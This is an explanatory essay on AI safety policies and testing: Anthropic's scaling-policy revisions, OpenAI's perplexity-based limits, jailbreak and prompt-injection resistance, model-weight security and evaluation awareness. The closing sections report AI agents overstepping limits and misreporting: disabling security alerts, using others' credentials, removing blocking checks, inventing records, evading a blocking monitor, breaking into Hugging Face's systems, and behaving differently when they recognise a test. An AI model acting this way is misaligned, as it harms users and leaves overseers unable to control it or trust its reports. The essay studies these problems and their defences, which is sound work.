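Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's first framework. The policy consisted of if-then commitments, under which the company would introduce specified safeguards if a model exceeded a specified level of capability. One attraction of this format is that people can agree on what to do about a danger while disagreeing about when, or whether, it will arrive.

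Anthropic called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, planning to define them once it knew more about what such models could do.

The policy worked fairly well at first. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built classifiers that block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons in prompts and answers, and it began using the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic announcing the policy.

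In February 2026 the company replaced the policy with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) gave two main reasons. The first was that the thresholds were much harder to apply than expected, because models spent a long time in a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models now passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. This is the third state again. Better evidence was slow to arrive, and by the time a long study was finished, more powerful models were already available.

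Anthropic protected its own models by adding the safeguards despite the ambiguity. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the possibility that a model had reached one turned out to be a weak argument for asking a competitor to spend money.

The other reason was that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the higher levels. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls the security needed to protect model weights from the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". If a company cannot provide the safeguards that an if-then commitment requires, the commitment obliges it to stop.

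This gives a company a strong motive not to find that a model has crossed the threshold. It can avoid that finding without lying, by choosing a milder test, reading a doubtful result generously or rewriting the definition. This is much easier in the zone of ambiguity, where results leave more to interpret. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

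### A trial with nine successes

Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence on biology and described the results as ambiguous. A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026) shows how even a careful study can produce ambiguous results. They asked 153 novices to attempt the kind of laboratory work needed to produce a virus. One group could use mid-2025 language models, while the other had only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

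The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, and nine successes are too few to establish whether AI helped. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by almost four-fifths to nearly tripling it. The trial therefore can't show whether AI meets a policy threshold set at "doubles a novice's chance".

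The researchers would have needed about 640 participants, roughly four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. They could also have made the task easier so that more people finished, but then the result would have been weaker evidence about the dangerous task. Neither change would have solved the timing problem, since developers had released stronger models by the time the results appeared.

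The trial is still useful evidence against the most alarming possibility, that models from mid-2025 made most novices competent. If they had, far more than four of the 77 would have finished. A moderate effect remains possible, and the capability thresholds that companies care about may well lie in that range.

### Graded goals in place of commitments

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plans now appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap as "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" rather than hard commitments. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report that describes what its models can do, how they might cause harm and how well its safeguards work. Outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances.

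Some of the Roadmap's goals are themselves threshold criteria. One was to build an internal system to find jailbreaks of the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and for its findings to match or exceed everything found by participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties that had run from April to September. Anthropic assessed the result itself, and the threshold was relative to what a particular group of participants found.

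Other goals are looser. Anthropic met one by launching "moonshot" research projects on information security, since the goal required only that they be launched. In April it replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Another goal is to implement "a number of systematic measures" to make Claude follow its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. A company could meet this goal with two weak measures, because it doesn't specify how many are needed or how effective they must be.

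The Risk Reports also express risk as a matter of degree. The headline claims in the misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) are that some dangers are "very unlikely" and that the expected harm from others is "low". A reader can disagree with these judgements, but there is no stated level of likelihood at which the company would have to stop.

Critics objected mainly to the loss of that stopping point. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary on the company's record, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin says version 3 abandons "unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, responded to Calvin's wider criticisms by listing costly things Anthropic had done for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

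Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, had defended it in a post when it came out. He accepted that people had read the old policy as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he pointed out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also thought that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work.

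Anthropic changed the policy under its own rules and before it had reached the higher levels, so it is hard to argue from the text that the company broke a promise. But the critics are right that the public lost the old policy's main value, which was that it bound the company in advance, because a company isn't really bound by a rule it can rewrite as the threshold gets closer.

Companies can still pause without a rule that requires it. In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement to version 3.1 that it can pause whenever it sees fit. It has since delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, according to the Greek outlet Infocom, which cites TechCrunch. Calvin's complaint would still apply even if Anthropic paused often, because outsiders can't predict or enforce a pause that depends on the company's discretion.

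### Doubling the pace of AI progress

Version 3 kept some capability thresholds, but the wording of the one for automated AI research was ambiguous. It covered AI that could compress two years of progress into one. After readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace at which AI capabilities improve, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant the pace.

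The two readings lead to very different conclusions. METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If the threshold were a doubling of productivity, Anthropic would have passed it even if that estimate were five times too high. But its models' scores had been rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

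The estimate is therefore just below two, and the interval includes values above and below two. METR's best guess was also that AI caused only about 80% of the acceleration, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). By the simplest calculation, AI contributed 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. The same calculation at the top of the interval gives about 2.4, so a doubling due to AI remained possible.

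Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that it had not reached its early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Then, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases this finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the company had written in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model itself probably didn't meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the documentation concerns a single model and the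 filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

Acting on a forecast avoids waiting for proof that may come too late, but it makes the finding harder to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about a threshold that Anthropic applies to itself.

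Anthropic had found a better way to handle this ambiguity earlier in the year. Its old policy required it to explain how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models once a model crossed a threshold for automating research. In February the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out had become difficult and more subjective than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. In effect, it treated uncertainty about whether the model had crossed the threshold as enough reason to publish the report.

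### A shared limit measured by perplexity

OpenAI's proposals of November 2026 address two of Anthropic's complaints, that thresholds are ambiguous and that one company can't act alone. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. On 30 November OpenAI turned this into two principles. The first is that there should be limits, which can change over time, on how smart AI becomes relative to people. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

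This is an if-then commitment for the whole industry, with a number in place of a description such as "many hardened systems". To calculate the number, testers give a model a text it hasn't seen and look at how well it predicts each token. In an example from Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the model reads "I really like" and the next word is "chocolate". If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 20%, its score for that token is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. At 50% the score would be 0.69. The average score over all *N* tokens is the log-perplexity:

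L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Here each *p* is the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^L, and lower values mean better predictions. Pachocki published approximate values for OpenAI's models on the company's own code. The last column shows e^−L, the typical probability (a geometric mean) that a model assigns to the correct token.

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
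|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The Critical threshold describes a recognisable danger that is hard to test for. Perplexity is easier to test because it can be measured precisely and without clever prompts, and it hasn't saturated as ordinary benchmarks do. But a perplexity limit would not refer to any particular danger, and nobody can say why it should be 0.70 rather than 0.65 or 0.75. Pachocki writes that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which value, and that he doesn't know which ones will appear next.

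Perplexity doesn't exactly track how often a model's best guess is correct. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 51% three times in a row guesses right every time and has a log-perplexity of 0.67. A model that gives the correct token 95%, 95% and 40%, with the other 60% on a single wrong token in the last case, makes one mistake but has a lower log-perplexity of 0.34.

Comparing laboratories is harder still, as Pachocki concedes. Models from different companies divide text into tokens differently. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose OpenAI's model splits a piece of code into 1,000 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.76, for a total of 760. If a rival's model predicts the whole piece equally well but splits it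 into 1,300 tokens, its log-perplexity is 760/1,300, or about 0.58. The rival's model would appear to be far past a limit of 0.70 that OpenAI's hadn't reached, despite being no better at predicting the code.

A simple fix for this is to divide the total by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens. OpenAI employees responded to Manheim's point by saying that adjusting for the difference wasn't hard. He agreed that it was possible, but thought a company making a good-faith proposal shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule was unfair to them.

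The choice of text is a more serious problem. A model trained on a lot of code will predict code well, whatever else it can do. Pachocki accepts that OpenAI's code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what the company trained them on. The same could be true of a competitor's model with a different mix of training data. Infocom reports that outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures because the code is private. If it were public, developers could train on it and the scores would mean little. A neutral body could keep a secret test and run it on everyone's models, but the developers would have to agree on its contents.

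Even a perfect comparison would cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Later training can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Between the two releases, OpenAI added step-by-step reasoning, which Pachocki says drastically increased capability without changing perplexity. A perplexity limit set slightly below GPT-4's value in 2023 might therefore not have triggered stronger safeguards for GPT-5.2.

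Developers could also game the limit. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a company could easily make a model's perplexity worse while barely harming the abilities it cared about. Manheim replied that perplexity is harder to game than most measures, though he agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy. Both agreed that a limit on pretraining alone isn't enough. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power developers use.

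OpenAI does say "alongside other evaluations", so it could use other tests to cover later training. It has said less about what would allow developers to go past the first limit. It wants the criteria to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, and Pachocki mentions a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning. But according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters observed that his proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone currently knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, developers who agreed to the limit would face the same pressure Anthropic did with ASL-4, and could either stop indefinitely or lower the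 standard for resuming.

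## Resistance to attack: when an opponent adapts

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, its safeguards have to withstand people who are trying to defeat them. A low failure rate is then less reassuring. If a model fails on one task in 10,000, an ordinary user will rarely notice, but an attacker will look for that task and use it repeatedly.

The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, while in a prompt injection it is an outsider whose text the model reads on an innocent user's behalf. An attacker who steals the weights bypasses the safeguards altogether.

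### Why nobody passes for good

The argument that no system can permanently pass a test of resistance has three premises. There is no complete list of possible attacks, attackers can study a defence before choosing how to attack it, and one successful attack can be copied. If all three are true, passing a test shows only that the testers' attacks failed, and somebody will eventually find an attack that works and share it.

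The first premise is strongest for prompt injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, compares it with SQL injection, in which somebody types a database command into an ordinary form field and the database runs it. Programmers can stop this completely by sending their own command separately from the user's text, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation because it receives a single stream of tokens and predicts the next one, whoever wrote the earlier ones. A filter that blocks known attack phrases doesn't help much, because an attacker can reword them endlessly. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection "will never be properly mitigated in the same way".

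Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's browser agent, called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. In September 2026 OpenAI still claimed only that Astra resisted such attacks better than Sol.

The software developer Willison (2025) objects to calling a defence worthwhile because it works 99% of the time. He argues that if protection against SQL injection were only 99% effective, no activity that relied on SQL databases would be safe. He is right about systems where attackers can keep trying and one successful attack would be a disaster. For an agent that can do little damage, a 99% defence may be useful.

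The premise also seems to fail when an agent lacks the means to do what an attacker wants. An agent that has no way to send money can't send any, however cleverly somebody words an email to it. David C recommends limits of this kind, which ordinary software enforces whatever the model does. One version gives a model that reads a stranger's email no more privileges than the stranger would get. "No payment tool is available while the agent reads outside email" is a threshold criterion that an engineer can check. The agent may still write a misleading summary of the email, and it will be less useful to someone who wanted it to pay bills.

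Physical limits can protect model weights in a similar way, because the largest models' weights take up terabytes. If the only link out of a data centre carries at most one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes takes 23 days. At ten kilobytes a second, it takes more than six years. The limit applies to every attack that uses the link, including attacks nobody has thought of, much as certified robustness covers every small change to an image. But it doesn't prevent the theft of a second copy stored elsewhere, or stop an employee from walking out with a disk. The experts RAND interviewed for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

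### What attackers know, and what they can copy

A test with a fixed list of attacks favours the defender, who may have prepared for that list. In adaptive testing, testers study the defence and design attacks to defeat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences this way and found that most failed.

Real attackers may know less than such testers. OpenAI trained a language model to find prompt injections against its browser agent and let it read the agent's full reasoning, which the company doesn't show to outsiders. OpenAI hopes this advantage will help it find attacks before outsiders do, and it reports that its automated attacker discovered strategies its human testers had missed. Outsiders, who have to rely on the agent's visible behaviour, can still learn a lot, but their failed attempts may reveal them if somebody is monitoring the system.

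But a pass that depends on secrecy no longer holds once someone leaks the details. Developers also can't rely on secrecy for open-weight models, because anyone can download them. An attacker can study a downloaded copy for as long as they like, and the developer will never see the failed attempts.

Attacks are easiest to copy when many people use the same system. Someone who finds a jailbreak for a popular chatbot can post it online, and thousands of people can try it that day. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can fix the weakness for everyone at once, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, so that an old attack doesn't start working again unnoticed.

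Model theft is different because a method of breaking into one company's network may not work on another's. A state also has good reason to keep its methods secret, since using a hidden software flaw can expose it. But RAND points out that states reuse their tools across many operations, so each further attack costs them much less than the first. A single theft may also be enough, because the thief then has the whole model.

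The argument therefore refutes the claim that a model "can't be jailbroken". A narrower claim could still be true, for example that an outsider with a normal account and ten hours to try will probably fail.

### The same model at two attack budgets

Such a claim needs an attack budget, meaning the time, number of tries, skill and access that a test gives an attacker. For example, OpenAI reports that prompt injection attacks on Astra succeed 8.5% of the time when each attack gets fifteen tries. If a customer's pass mark is a success rate below 10%, Astra passes at fifteen tries, but the result at other budgets depends on how the tries are related.

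| Tries with the same attack | Success rate if every try is independent | Success rate if an attack always works or never does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 8.5% |
| 15 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 45% | 8.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 8.5% |

If the tries are independent, an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 tries implies a chance of about 0.6% per try. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is about 45% (1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰), so the same model fails the 10% pass mark.

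If 8.5% of attacks always work and the rest never do, repeating a failed attack gains nothing, but the attacker can switch to another one. Ten attacks chosen at random would have a 59% chance of including at least one that works, so the model would fail at that budget too. The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes, and testers can find out where only by measuring the success rate at several budgets. Both calculations assume that the attacker learns nothing from failure, so they overstate the model's resistance.

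A developer can reduce the number of tries an attacker gets. Suppose a jailbreak has the same 0.6% chance of working on each try, and the developer detects 5% of failed tries and closes the account. If *p* is the chance of success and *d* the chance of detection after a failure, the chance of succeeding before losing the account is

p/(p + (1 − p) × d).

The attacker's chance of success is about 11% per account, whereas an attacker with unlimited tries and no risk of detection would eventually succeed. On average, the attacker would need about nine accounts. If the developer detected 20% of failures, the chance would fall to about 3% per account, and the attacker would need about 35. Needing that many accounts is a minor nuisance if each requires only an email address, but a serious obstacle if each requires a different person's passport.

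### Hours of expert work

The attack budget can also be stated in hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures how long the institute's experts need to find a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. The institute found one for every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail test would have failed them all, but the time required shows which systems are harder to break.

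| System | Kind of request | Expert time to find a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Leading system released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| A model described by the institute's red-team lead | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

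The third and fourth rows come from the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, and the last from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A developer could truthfully advertise the five-hour result while the same model was jailbroken in ten minutes on other subjects, so any pass threshold measured in hours has to specify the kind of request.

The large difference between the first two systems is probably real. Each time seems to come from a single search and depends partly on luck. But if the systems were equally hard to break, with success equally likely in every minute of work, the chance that the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first would be 1/(1 + 42), or about 2%. The experts also broke the earlier system with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new attack for the later one. The gap between six and seven hours is far too small to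 show a real difference, especially as those tests covered different subjects.

More capable models aren't automatically more resistant to attack. In data from a public competition, the UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Resistance seems to depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into it.

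At $200 an hour, seven hours of an expert's work would cost $1,400, which a small criminal group could still easily afford. The institute expects a novice to need far longer, so the result is more reassuring about lone amateurs than about anyone who can hire an expert.

The number of attempts in an hour of expert work can also vary widely. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute's red team used its own software to send a model thousands of prompts. An expert typing each prompt by hand could send far fewer in the same time. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. If attackers get a similar tool, a system that once withstood ten hours of expert work may be broken with very little, even if its safeguards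 are no weaker.

The latest results suggest that universal jailbreaks are still fairly easy to find. According to the security firm Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI patched the jailbreaks it received, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

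Bounties and public competitions let many more people attack a system. Participants in one exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Gray Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. This count is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, since 62,000 successes in 100,000 attempts would be much worse than 62,000 in 100 million. It also depends on how many people took part and what counted as a separate vulnerability.

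An unclaimed bounty can be useful evidence if the organiser records how long people tried. Suppose 50 skilled people each spend 40 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and none succeeds. By the rule of three, with hours in place of trials, people like them would need at least 667 hours on average to find one, at 95% confidence. Without a record of the hours, the bounty may be unclaimed because hardly anyone tried. Someone who found an attack might also keep it if it was worth more to them than the reward.

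### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels for protecting model weights from theft and named the attacker each level should stop, which turned an open-ended demand for better security into five threshold criteria.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | One measure added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights stored only on servers |
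| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation of stored weights from outside networks |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. A company can fail SL4 and still pass SL2, and SL2 may be enough for a model that no state would try to steal.

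RAND defines each level and lists suggested measures for it, but doesn't offer the lists as a complete standard. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company has adopted the measures, but the company could adopt every measure for SL3 and still lose its weights to a criminal syndicate. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but were deeply divided about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

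The definitions also allow some attacks to succeed. Suppose a company stops 95% of the standard operations that states mount against it, which seems to satisfy "most". If it faces ten in a year, there is still a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. Setting a pass mark for each operation therefore requires estimating how many operations to expect.

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible to reach. Anthropic cited this finding when it replaced its policy. RAND didn't believe that standard industry methods and off-the-shelf products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

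Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of requirements for reaching SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work for a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft describes the attacker as roughly 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend several years and up to $1 billion on an operation.

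This attack budget is very clear, but nobody could afford to test a data centre against it. As with an airliner's one-in-a-billion failures, the case for SL5 would have to rest mainly on the design, with tests using much smaller attacks as supporting evidence. Reading the figure as the full price of an attack would also understate what states can do, because they have already paid for many of their tools and for access to other networks.

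Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that SL5 requires secure sites and counterintelligence that only governments can provide. Companies are probably still far from SL5. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, the speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, but noted that they don't publish their levels.

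Even an isolated network needs training data from outside, and an attacker can hide harmful material in it. The draft standard requires companies to screen incoming data and hold it in a separate area before letting it in. But Thiergart and colleagues accept that today's best defences are not enough against sophisticated attackers. The highest level of security therefore depends partly on recognising hostile content, which is also the unsolved problem in prompt injection.

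Protecting the weights doesn't protect the techniques and know-how behind a model, which a rival might also want. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) sets out five separate security levels for this knowledge. Such knowledge is harder to contain than terabytes of weights because an employee can reveal some of it in a brief conversation.

### When the named attacker goes out of date

Specifying the attacker a system must resist makes a pass threshold possible, but real attackers improve while that specification stays the same. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing firm Irregular, gives some idea of how fast. Irregular had models look for ways into real software and hardware in which it had planted no flaws. Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges and Astra on 63%. On the hard ones, success rose from 17% with Sol to 39% with Astra, though neither model solved any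 in the top category. A criminal group with a tool like Astra could probably attempt operations that RAND expected only from more capable attackers.

Developers can restrict who uses their strongest models for hacking, but this helps only until open-weight models catch up. The UK AI Security Institute cited outside estimates from 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones.

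The usual reply is to give each pass an expiry date and test again. RAND expected its own lists of measures to need correction over time. But the time between tests has to suit the speed at which attacks improve. Suppose better tools halve the time needed to find a jailbreak every six months, and the pass mark is six hours of expert work. A system that lasts 12 hours in January would last six in July and three the following January. With yearly tests, it would be below the pass mark for half the year without anyone noticing. To stay at or above six hours all year, it would have to last 24 hours in the first test.

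Testers can reduce this delay by also testing after important events, such as the release of a stronger model or the publication of a new attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes plans to have the company's models continuously attack the barriers around its research systems. This would catch known kinds of weakness quickly but would be less reliable against a state whose methods the models can't reproduce.

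A retest also has to cover the version that people use. After the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times. But according to The Decoder, a configuration problem in the deployed system prevented the institute from verifying how well the final version held up. The fixes may have worked well, but the outside evidence was still about the version that failed.

Frequent retesting is more useful against jailbreaks than against theft of model weights. Developers can fix a newly discovered jailbreak to prevent later misuse, but if testers find a way to steal the weights, someone may already have used it, and a fix won't recover the weights. To pass a weight security test, a system therefore needs enough margin to stay secure until the next test.

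## Alignment and honesty: when the system can recognise the test

People who test a model's resistance to attack worry mainly that attackers will adapt. In an alignment test, the model itself may adapt to the test. Alignment here means acting within what developers and users intend. It includes honesty because, if the model misreports its work, people can't tell whether it stayed within those limits.

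Intentions are hard to turn into a list of rules. At OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too. The wording gave the agent some excuse, but hardly anyone would have wanted that result. OpenAI describes the case in *How we measure alignment* and accepts that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, so the company relies on samples of behaviour. It runs fixed sets of test tasks and watches models during training and real work. It also uses auditor agents, which are AI agents that try to make another model misbehave and adjust each attempt to the model's last response. Auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

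Test results predict how a model will behave in use only if it behaves the same way in both settings. A metal rod bends the same way on a test bench as in a car, but a language model can often tell a test from real use and may therefore behave differently.

### Signs that a model has recognised a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Clues include contradictory tool responses, artificial data, and obstacles that look planted. Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about a test, so they miss any recognition the model doesn't write down.

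Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run in 2025. Newer models have reached higher rates, but the tests differ too much to treat the results as a single trend. The last two rows of the table come from a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

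| Setting | Model | Runs with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Original Codex conversations at OpenAI | Several | 0.76% |
| Simulated continuations of those conversations | Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's deception tests | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's deception tests, same reasoning effort | Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's deception tests, maximum reasoning effort | Astra | 50.6% |
| A test of whether models respect warnings | Six OpenAI models | 57.0% to 83.7% |
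| Comparable real work in Codex | The same six models | 4.6% to 23.5% |

The last row shows that models also suspect a test when there isn't one. This could be dangerous in itself, since a model that mistakes a customer's real database for a test database may be careless with it.

### What a recognised test still shows

Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests. It misbehaves at a rate *t* in those and at a rate *u* in the rest. Testers then measure

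r × t + (1 − r) × u.

If the unrecognised tests resemble real use, the relevant failure rate is *u*. A model that misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks, but never in a test it recognises, would fail only 0.1% of tests if it recognised 99% of them.

The rule of three weakens in the same way. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is normally 0.1%. If the model recognised 50.6% of those runs as tests and always behaved well in them, only 1,482 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the bound doubles to 0.2%. If it recognised 99% of them, mostly without mentioning it, only 30 useful runs remain and the bound is about 10%. Testers can't solve this by discarding the runs with signs of recognition and trusting the rest, because the most tempting opportunities to misbehave may look the most like traps.

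Some improvements in test scores are still real. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo on scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing some other agenda. The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. After training, the rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

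OpenAI warned that better recognition of tests might have distorted the results. The worry was justified, because the same project found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested. But for recognition to explain all of o3's improvement, the trained model would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests, assuming that the original recognised none and that behaviour in unrecognised tests didn't change. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the training also improved the model's behaviour.

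Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they compared respected warnings less often in a test than in similar real work, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. This may be because a model that expects prompt injection treats a warning in a tool's output as a stranger's instruction that it should ignore.

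The study matched test cases to real ones only approximately and covered only six models. Still, OpenAI reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. So the test may be good enough for a relative grade but not for a pass mark. If a seventh model scored 60% in the test and its gap fell in the same range, it would respect warnings between 70% and 97% of the time in real use, so a company that required 80% couldn't tell whether the model had passed.

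### A score of zero

Some of Astra's best results are hard to interpret for this reason. In one test, a second model blocks a risky command and tells the agent not to try anything similar. OpenAI reports that Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the test of respecting warnings, the failure rate was 64% for Sol and 19% for Astra. OpenAI built both tests after Astra had finished training, so it could not have trained the model on them.

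Another test followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target nearby that was outside the assignment. Sol attacked the easier target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. However, Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in only 1.3% of runs. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

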